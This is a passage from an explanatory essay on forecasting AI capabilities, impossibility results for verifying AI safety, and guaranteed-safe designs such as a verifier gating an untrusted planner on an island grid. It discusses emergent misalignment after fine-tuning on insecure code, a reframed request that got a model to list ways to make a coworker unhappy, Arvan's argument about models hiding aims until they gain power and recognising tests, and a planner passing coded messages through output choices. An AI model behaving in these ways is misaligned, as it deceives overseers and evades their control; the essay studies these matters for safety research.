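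accuracy ≈ p^L.

| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

If all ten tokens of an answer must be correct, a series of models whose per-token accuracy improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99 seems to go from incompetence to near mastery. The test may also be too short to show the early progress, because a model with a 0.1% success rate has about an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test.

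Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by giving GPT-3 models addition and multiplication problems. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict scoring. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under either exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. Finally, they produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as correctly reproduced only if the error fell below a cutoff.

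This is strong evidence that many of the published jumps came from the scoring, but much weaker evidence that developers can forecast what matters for safety, because many harms depend on a whole task succeeding. A program that breaks into a server usually fails if one step is wrong, so exact match is a reasonable way to score it, and the success rate at writing such programs can rise from almost nothing to 90% between two models. An engineer could in principle forecast that rise from the token accuracy, but would have to predict the token accuracy very precisely. For a 100-token answer, predicting a token accuracy of 0.98 when the true figure is 0.99 means predicting 13% success instead of 37%.

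The independence assumption is also false, as the paper acknowledges. The calculation could be far off for an agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again, because a wrong token then only delays it. The calculation also requires someone to have chosen the task and written down its correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues say their paper does not rule out emergent abilities, and other scientists told Quanta Magazine that it doesn't fully dispel the idea. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that better scoring smooths out some jumps in performance but not others.

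### The same data can produce different abilities

Some of the remaining jumps seem to depend on chance. A random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator) determines a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Developers usually train one model of each size, so they rarely see what another seed would have produced. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks got larger, but someone who trained only one network at each size could have seen a sudden jump when a seed happened to fall into the successful group. The two groups remained when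 the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation.

The researchers found something similar in a small but real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced part of the final layers in each with new random values, and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When these questions made up a tenth of the data, some copies never learned to give a valid answer and scored near zero, while others scored at or above the guessing rate. All copies of a model three times larger learned to give valid answers. Much of the difference between the smaller copies therefore came from whether they learned the exam's format, which is a modest ability.

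Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a network when a new ability emerges. They used Pythia, a family of research models saved at many points during training, and examined ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that required the model to continue a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded. All twenty models at the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next. At the same point, the network acquired new attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Copying these patterns from the version after the jump into the version before it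 gave the earlier version most of the ability.

These results qualify Margaret Mitchell's point that a model's abilities come from its data, because the data were identical across runs and only some runs acquired the ability. In both studies the differences shrank as the models grew, so a very large model will probably learn simple skills like these whatever its seed. The uncertainty would then be greatest for tasks a model can only just manage, though nobody has tested this by training a frontier model 80 times with different seeds.

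### Forecasting a named task

A developer who has already chosen a task can fit a curve to the scores of smaller models and extend it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often the scores follow a curve that would allow this. They took results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks and checked whether each score y depended on the model's loss in a simple way, for example

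y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

with x a measure of loss on held-out text and a, b and c fitted constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The 39% is the share of tasks with a well-behaved curve, not the share of forecasts that came true, since nobody in the study made a forecast and then checked it against later results. The share also depends on how the experiments were set up. The team had a second set of results from another group for ten of the tasks, and three of the ten showed a different pattern in that set. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell irregularly in one set of experiments and followed a clean curve in the other. The two groups had formatted the task differently, with different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues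 add that better methods may remove some of these difficulties.

Accurately forecasting a model's score on a multiple-choice test requires predicting the probabilities it will give to the wrong options as well as the correct one (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 3% and the most likely wrong option 1%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 10% and 15%. It has improved by the measure that scaling laws predict, but it answers wrongly. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this effect in five model families. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated closely with computing power for about 90% of the questions. The figure fell to about 40% when they measured that probability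 relative to the other options.

Newer methods predict performance better, though under more controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in computing power. The evidence is 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, scored on twelve popular benchmarks. This result conflicts with the 39% figure less than it appears to, because one team controlled all of the training runs and used fewer, better-established benchmarks.

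The lowest error comes from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which forecasts with a neural network instead of a chosen formula. The network is trained on the histories of public models, and it predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its mean absolute error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted S-shaped curves. It also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data. An error of about two points is small enough to plan with. But the network needs earlier scores on the task, and the average error over 66 tasks can be low even if two or three forecasts are badly wrong. If the tasks measure hazards, those two or three might be the most important ones.

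Researchers have also used rather easy tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that nobody had tested the earlier methods on reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. These tasks are closer to the skills needed to attack a network or make a toxin than common-sense quizzes are.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even ones nobody could have named in advance. If this held in general, developers might avoid forecasting by testing one model thoroughly and applying the results to others with the same data and loss. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites work by Liu and colleagues that found substantial differences between models with nearly identical losses, so the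 rule is at least disputed. It would also be least useful for a frontier model, which has usually reached a lower loss than any model already tested.

The loss measures a model only at the end of its first stage of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which later training brought out latent abilities, so that models trained with similar amounts of computing power performed very differently. A company that sells access to a model and lets customers train it further therefore no longer controls one of the inputs to its forecast of what the model will be able to do.

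People who forecast by judgement can also be badly wrong. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Their median forecast for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. This is a single miss, but the forecasters had a fixed test, a published starting score and less than a year to look ahead, all of which are often missing when someone forecasts a dangerous ability.

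### What OpenAI learned about Astra in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level can, without human help, either find and exploit severe, previously unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI based its statement on preliminary tests from the preceding days and on outside experts' assessments. It called the result a "potential shift in capabilities", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026). It had not classified Astra as critical and was still evaluating it.

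OpenAI had foreseen the category of harm. Cybersecurity is a risk area in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the first version to December 2023. But the company didn't know how much of the ability Astra had until it tested the model. These reports don't show what OpenAI's staff privately expected, so the announcement doesn't prove that they were surprised. The company did have to strengthen its controls afterwards. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter requirements and moved development into isolated environments with restricted network access. Some work on a model that could perhaps break into well-defended systems had therefore been done under controls that OpenAI no longer considered sufficient.

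A scaling law would not have prevented this. OpenAI could have used one to predict roughly what loss Astra would reach, but not whether the model could turn an unknown flaw into a working attack, which the company needed to know.

### Emergent misalignment

A model can also behave in an unforeseen way using only abilities that everyone knew it had. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in Nature in 2026. They fine-tuned models, which means they trained finished models a little further, on about 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. The examples were only about programming.

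The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programmers. On a selected set of open-ended questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues selected these questions for bringing out the behaviour, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

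Control models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so the cause wasn't simply further training on programs. A second control used code that was just as insecure, differing only in that the user had asked for it as teaching material, and those models did not change in this way either. The models that did change apparently learned from their examples what kind of assistant would slip a flaw into a user's program, and applied that to other subjects.

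Researchers have since offered explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment that a model gained in earlier training. A team at OpenAI (Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found patterns of internal activity that they associate with personas. One of these, a "toxic persona", had the strongest control over the misaligned behaviour and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. A developer could check a fine-tuned model for this warning sign before releasing it, but a hospital that wants to know whether its own harmless-looking examples will have a strange side effect still has to train the model first.

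A narrow system limits this kind of surprise because it can produce only certain kinds of output. If someone retrains one of the ACAS Xu networks on bad data, it may give terrible advice, but that advice will still be one of five commands to an aircraft, so an engineer can list the ways it could be wrong. Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model to write code can't make such a list, because the model can still answer questions about medicine, money or a user's marriage, and the fine-tuning may change those answers too.

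### Whether the forecasts are enough for a list of hazards

For a familiar task with a good test, developers can sometimes predict a model's later accuracy to within a few points, using scores from smaller models or from earlier in the same training run. The premise that makers learn a model's abilities only after training is therefore too strong for such tasks. It holds up better for difficult tasks that need many correct steps, and for changes in behaviour after fine-tuning. It is right about abilities that nobody has thought to measure, because every forecasting method starts from a chosen task and some scores on it.

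Safety engineers need to list hazards before they can estimate how likely each one is. Forecasts contribute almost nothing to the list, which people have to write from their knowledge of fields such as crime, medicine and war. They can identify broad categories reasonably well, as OpenAI did with cybersecurity long before Astra, but specific cases are harder. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 solely for that purpose. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. A hazard list for the game would presumably have covered violence and sexual content, but might well have omitted topics unrelated to fantasy, such as tax advice.

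A developer can guard against hazards on the list without a precise forecast by assuming the worst. It can treat the next model as capable of serious cyberattacks from the first day of training, keep it isolated, and relax the controls only if tests after training justify it. This wastes some money and time whenever the model turns out to be harmless, but it would have avoided the gap that OpenAI had to close in August. The only protection against hazards that nobody has listed is to limit what the model can reach, which is much easier for the invoice processor's owner than for the seller of an agent for any computer task. The owner doesn't have to predict whether the model could learn to attack a bank, because it can't send anything to one. The seller does have to predict this, because customers expect the agent to log in to their banks.

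## What impossibility theorems rule out

Developers who can't forecast everything a model will be able to do might check the finished model instead, but no single program can determine, for every other program, including AI models, whether it could ever cause harm. This follows from a theorem known since 1953. Several recent papers try to extend results of this kind into a proof that nobody can show an advanced AI system to be safe, but the 1953 theorem rules out much less than some of these papers claim.

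### No program can check every program

The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If someone had written such a halting tester, a programmer could write another program that runs the tester on its own code, then loops forever if the tester predicts it will stop and stops if the tester predicts it will loop. The tester would be wrong about this program either way.

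Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this result to show that a universal harm checker is impossible:

1. Suppose there is a checker that always finishes and always correctly reports whether a program R, run on an input D, would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I for which someone wants to know whether T halts.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
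4. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T halts, so it is safe exactly when T runs forever.
5. Give the new program to the checker. The answer reveals whether T halts.
6. This works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this from harm to almost anything a program does. If some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function has that property. The theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, such as never outputting a working recipe for a nerve agent. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as being shorter than 100 lines, which an algorithm can easily check.

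### One program, one model, one agent

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is very pessimistic about containing powerful AI, notes that Alfonseca's proof works "only for arbitrary programs". Engineers have proved that two programs written with a proof in mind meet their specifications: seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for C.

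The theorem also permits a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A company could deploy only the programs that such a checker approves, though this would mean rejecting some safe ones. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or poverty. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't prove this claim about usefulness.

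A language model on its own falls outside the theorem for another reason. The halting problem is unsolvable only for programs with no limit on their memory. A model with fixed parameters takes input of limited length and does a limited amount of computing for each token, so it always stops if the developer caps the length of its answers. Given a precise definition of harm, its safety is therefore decidable in principle by trying every input. This is impossible in practice, because there are some 10^5000 possible texts of only 1,000 tokens. A computer that tried 10^18 of them per second would need 10^4982 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

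This theoretical bound may not apply to an agent that can write notes to a file and read them back later. With unlimited storage and no limit on the number of steps, such an agent could carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem would apply to it. Real disks are finite, but a one-terabyte disk has about 2^(8,000,000,000,000) possible states, so this limit helps little in practice. An operator can restore a smaller bound by ending each run after a fixed number of steps and erasing the files.

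### Building only what can be checked

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) and its 2025 journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that developers should start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of trying to check arbitrary models. Halting is the clearest example of such a property. Each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers finishes. Running the network in an agent's loop can remove that guarantee, but a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps restores it.

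Their other construction is a filter. A judge function J(i, o) returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. The system runs J on every output and replaces any that J rejects with a standard reply that J accepts. The whole system then satisfies J on every input, whatever the model has learned, and nobody has to examine the model. The invoice processor's check of account numbers against the supplier register is such a filter, and its J takes a few lines of code.

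The guarantee is only as good as J, and Melo and colleagues say that defining J is the main difficulty in practice. Nobody has written a J for "this text helps no one do serious harm". Judging outputs one at a time is also a problem because harmlessness, unlike halting when an engineer stacks layers, is often lost when a system combines its outputs. For example, ten emails might each be acceptable but together persuade a pensioner to hand over her savings.

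### What it costs to verify a neural network

Verification programs prove a property for a whole range of inputs at once instead of checking each one. The team that built Reluplex and used it on ACAS Xu also proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose nodes output max(0, z). A proposed solution, here an input that violates the property, is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as solving many famous logic and scheduling puzzles.

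The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which equals 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up one such expression for each condition in the puzzle, and the verifier has to find out whether the sum can reach the number of conditions. (The full proof uses extra nodes to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A method that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this type, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

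That is a statement about the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two nodes compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, which only shows that the sum is at most 2. But if she splits the range at x = 0, one node is always zero in each half, so the sum is at most 1, which proves the claim. Modern verification programs do much the same on a large scale, calculating bounds for every node and splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

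*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven such programs on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours of computing per set. In a typical problem, the program receives an image classifier and one image, and must prove that the classifier gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from the original. The rules also allowed safety limits like those for ACAS Xu. The largest network that the teams attempted was probably VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though they may not have solved every problem in its set. GPT-3, from 2020, is more than a thousand times larger. One team had added a method that copes better with large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural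 networks "an open problem".

The winning program relies on software that can already handle transformers, the type of network behind most language models. But defining the property to verify is hard, and may be a bigger obstacle than size. A small change to a few pixels shouldn't change what an image shows, while adding the word "not" to a question often should change the answer.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

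Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, correctly applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify their own code. Consider a rule that turns each program into its next version. The main assumptions are that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never outputs anything must also count as unsafe and stay unsafe after the change. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version have the same safety status.

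He derives a "safety-generality dichotomy" from the theorem. He argues that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe, so only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. The derivation has a gap because the theorem is about all programs, not just the safe ones the dichotomy concerns. In his own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer only the input 0. Every new version is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always prints "no" gets every case right.

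A weaker claim does hold, which is that for some kinds of self-modification, no general test can tell whether a safe program will stay safe. Suppose the old version outputs 1 on input z if a given machine halts within z steps, and 0 otherwise. It always answers, so it is safe. Suppose the new version, on any input, first searches for a number on which the old version outputs 1, and answers only if it finds one. The new version then answers only if the machine halts, and no general test can determine that for every machine. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers can avoid these kinds of self-modification, but counts this as a loss of generality.

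In this argument, a system stops being "general" once the function it computes stops changing. A chatbot with frozen parameters would therefore count as narrow even if it could write contracts, poems and software. The distinction between general and narrow concerns change over time, so it supports checking each new version of a model separately, but not the argument that a model is unsafe because it has too many uses.

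He also objects to Melo's proposal by citing a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every property, whether it holds across all possible finite systems, even if each system can be checked individually. But he grants that exhaustive search could in principle certify a single finite system, and a hospital only needs a certificate for the system it runs. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing and Gödel that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. Limits on what an algorithm can decide in general also do not rule out proofs about particular properties of particular systems.

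### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) offers five arguments that alignment through machine learning is impossible. Two of them include mathematical claims that a reader can check fairly easily.

One impossibility result concerns the difficulty of verification. Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that takes their values as input, acting safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true in all 2^m cases, and deciding this is as hard as ruling out a violating input in a ReLU network. This argument is sound, but Yao also claims that verification is intractable at the error rates society would demand of powerful systems, such as one in a billion, and the proof doesn't show this. A formula that is false in just one case gives an error rate of 2^−m, so the proof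 works only for permitted error rates below that. For a permitted rate of one in a billion, it therefore covers only systems with 29 or fewer input bits, which have at most about 537 million possible inputs, few enough for a laptop to try them all.

The other claim, that safe parameter settings have "measure zero" and a random choice of parameters would therefore have no chance of being safe, rests on a faulty proof. Yao defines a safety margin M(w), the smallest distance between an input and the network's decision boundary when its parameters are w, and calls the network robustly safe if M(w) is at least ε. Yao then argues that an arbitrarily small change in w can always push the margin below ε. This is false when the margin is above ε, because the margin varies continuously with w, as the proof assumes. If ε is 0.1 and the margin is 0.3, a small enough change might reduce the margin to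 0.299, which is still safe. Any network whose margin exceeds ε is therefore surrounded by other safe networks, and together they have positive measure.

The paper's experiment is also hard to reconcile with the claim, though it measured how often harm occurred and not the margin. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%. Even if safe settings were much rarer, training might still find them, because it doesn't choose parameters at random. Training routinely finds settings that make a network produce fluent French, although hardly any random settings do.

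### Finite guardrails

Developers use guardrails, which are rules and filters meant to stop models from producing harmful output. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI disregard them. Vassilev builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

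The result presumably applies only to systems that accept ordinary language and answer it fairly freely, because no prompt can get past a filter that blocks everything. For those systems, it means that sellers can't truthfully promise unbreakable guardrails. It doesn't show how rare the successful prompts are, and if they were rare enough, the guardrails might work for years. Vassilev recommends continually testing and updating the guardrails, limiting the damage when they fail, and aiming to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. This is sensible but doesn't guarantee safety, because attackers' budgets can change. His result also doesn't apply to restrictions outside the model, such as denying it a network connection.

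### Advice that helps both sides

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) begins with a small experiment. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. They then wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to make them unhappy and wanted to be prepared, and it listed likely tactics with examples. A bully could send the second message too. The researchers wanted to know whether a smarter AI could find advice that helps the victim without helping the bully.

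They model the conflict as a game in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. Both players know the game but may not be able to work out their best strategies, and an AI with much more computing power gives them advice. Three conditions cannot all hold:

- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker work out his.
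- The AI doesn't know who is asking, so both players can get the same advice.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve systems of linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. It does not cover certain degenerate games with tied options.

A small game shows why the defender's strategy helps the attacker. A guard watches one of two doors and a burglar tries one. The owner loses 3 if the burglar tries the front door unwatched, 1 if he tries the back door unwatched, and nothing if he tries the watched door. If the guard watches the front with probability p, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) when the burglar tries the front and p when he tries the back. Her best plan makes the two equal, so p = 3/4. The burglar's best plan makes the expected loss the same whichever door she watches. If he tries the front with probability q, this requires 1 − q = 3q, so q = 1/4. He could have worked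 this out alone with two doors, but with thousands of options the hard part is finding out which ones matter. The defender's solution reveals them, so he only has to solve linear equations to find his own strategy.

"Harm" in this theorem means that the attacker learns his best strategy, which doesn't necessarily make the defender worse off. A guard who follows her plan loses 3/4 on average whichever door the burglar tries, even if he has read the plan. The people at risk are those who never asked for advice and defend themselves badly. The result is interesting only if the attacker couldn't have solved the game without help, which depends on an unproved but widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

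An AI can sometimes help the defender without helping the attacker by choosing which facts to reveal. Another of the team's games has four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice affects who wins, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If neither player knows the situation, each wins half the time. If the AI always announces the situation, each player wins whenever their own choice matters, so each again wins half the time. But if the AI announces only the two situations in which the defender's choice matters, she wins both of those and half of the rest, or 3/4 overall.

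The simplest way to avoid this problem is to know who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues suggest screening users or asking follow-up questions that an honest person could answer more easily than an attacker, though a patient attacker could fake the answers. A hospital can mostly solve the problem by giving a model only to its own staff. The seller of a public chatbot knows much less about who will use it, and in this case that does make a guarantee harder to give.

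### Endlessly many functions fit the same tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues for impossibility without using the theory of computation. In his Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Any test results from before that date would fit both functions equally well. Changing the date or the trigger gives endlessly many more such functions, so Arvan concludes that researchers can't know whether a model has learned a misaligned function until it misbehaves.

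The date has now passed, but a later one, such as 2030, would work just as well. One objection is that the same argument applies to anything we predict from past observations. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald anyone has examined fits both "green" and "green until some future date and blue afterwards", yet few people doubt that emeralds will stay green. If Arvan's argument showed that we know nothing about models, it would also show that we don't know whether bread will be nourishing next week.

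Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment because many more misaligned functions fit the data, but the number of functions doesn't determine how probable they are. Infinitely many functions fit a sound bridge's past behavior and predict that it will collapse next week, yet that doesn't make a collapse likely. The probability of each function depends on how training selects among them.

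Arvan's best reply is that a model with hidden aims, unlike an emerald, would have a reason to behave well until it could safely stop. He also points out that models can recognise tests. For a model like that, the second function is a sensible strategy, so researchers would see good behaviour in tests either way. This answers the comparison with emeralds well, at least for this one kind of failure, but it doesn't show that any particular model has hidden aims.

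The argument also works only against evidence from behaviour. A model has no clock, so it can change its behaviour on a date only if something in its input reveals the date, and testers can put a false date there. Engineers can sometimes learn more from inspection or proof than from testing. They can read the code of a train-door controller and see that it never refers to a date, and a proof like the one for ACAS Xu covers every input in its range, including untested ones. If two models would behave differently on some input, their parameters or the code around them must also differ, so in principle there is a difference to find. Nobody can yet find it reliably in a large language model, and Arvan thinks nobody ever will.

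Having real power is the hardest trigger to imitate in a test. Researchers can let a model run a simulated power grid, but Arvan is right that this isn't the same as real control over critical infrastructure, and the model may notice the difference. Engineers can still design the grid's equipment to reject dangerous commands, and try to prove that it will do so whichever function the model has learned.

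## Proving safety relative to a model of the world

The strongest constructive reply to the four-step argument is to build equipment that provably rejects dangerous commands. An engineer who can prove that no approved command leads to a forbidden outcome doesn't need to know everything the model can do. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because she checks particular commands rather than arbitrary programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen colleagues, develops this idea into a general framework.

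### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Under the framework's definition, a system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

- The safety specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
- The verifier shows, by a proof or a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model.
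- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should if possible allow for too many outcomes and not too few.

The ACAS Xu proof had no world model, so it couldn't rule out collisions. Bak and Tran could study collisions only because they added a simple description of how aircraft move.

In the framework, the AI system acts only by proposing plans. The verifier checks each plan against the specification and the world model, and only approved plans reach the equipment. Steve Omohundro, another of the co-authors, describes a strict version in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In this version, the AI must also supply a proof that its plan meets the specification, and a small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard,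 but a program of a few hundred lines, short enough for people to read, can check one. The gatekeeper can therefore stay simple however capable the AI becomes.

An approval can also cover only a limited period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that when the period ends, the system should shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved a new plan. A shorter period makes the proof easier because less can happen in it.

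### An island grid with an untrusted planner

Suppose a small island gets its electricity from a diesel generator, some wind turbines and a battery that holds 10 megawatt-hours. Every half hour, an AI planner that nobody trusts chooses the generator's output g, between 0 and 8 megawatts. (All the numbers here are illustrative.)

The only state variable is E, the energy in the battery. D is the net demand, meaning the islanders' consumption minus the wind power. The world model assumes that D stays between 4 and 7 megawatts and makes no claim about where in that range it will be. It also assumes that the generator obeys its settings and that the battery covers any difference between g and D, so that half an hour later

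E_next = E + 0.5(g − D).

The forbidden states are E < 1, when the battery can no longer keep the grid running and the island goes dark, and E > 10, when it overcharges. Before the verifier approves a setting g, it has to prove

1 ≤ E + 0.5(g − D) ≤ 10 for every D between 4 and 7.

There are infinitely many values of D, but E_next falls steadily as D rises, so two comparisons are enough:

E + 0.5(g − 7) ≥ 1 and E + 0.5(g − 4) ≤ 10.

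These also cover every moment within the half hour, because the highest and lowest possible charges each change at a constant rate from the starting value to their final values.

Say the battery holds 2 megawatt-hours and the planner proposes g = 4 to save fuel. If net demand is 7, the battery ends at 0.5, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns D = 7 as a counterexample. The planner then proposes g = 5.5. The battery will now end between 1.25 and 2.75, so the verifier approves the plan and the generator receives the setting.

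If the planner can't produce an acceptable plan in time, a backup controller takes over. It sets the generator to 7 megawatts if the battery holds 5 megawatt-hours or less, and to 4 megawatts otherwise. Over a half hour, the charge stays the same or rises by up to 1.5 megawatt-hours at the higher setting, and stays the same or falls by up to 1.5 at the lower one. The backup therefore keeps the battery within its limits from any permitted charge. Every approved plan ends at a permitted charge, so the backup can always take over afterward. The engineer repeats this reasoning for each half hour to prove that the battery never enters a forbidden state as long as the world model holds, whatever the planner's design, training or motives.

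Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework paper, describes a related design called the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier checks only that the backup could still recover the system after the next couple of steps, so nobody has to prove how the planner will behave over a year. The design depends on a safe backup, and switching everything off may not be safe. An island would soon lose power without its generator, and a self-driving car can't safely disable its controller on a motorway.

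The planner could still misuse the choices it has, for example by using the difference between 5.50 and 5.51 megawatts to pass a coded message to another system. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or none. On the island, a rule such as "use the lowest output that passes" would leave one correct answer, but then a few lines of code could replace the planner. The requirement makes more sense for problems whose single answer is hard to find.

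### How strong each part can be

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if people managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
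| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
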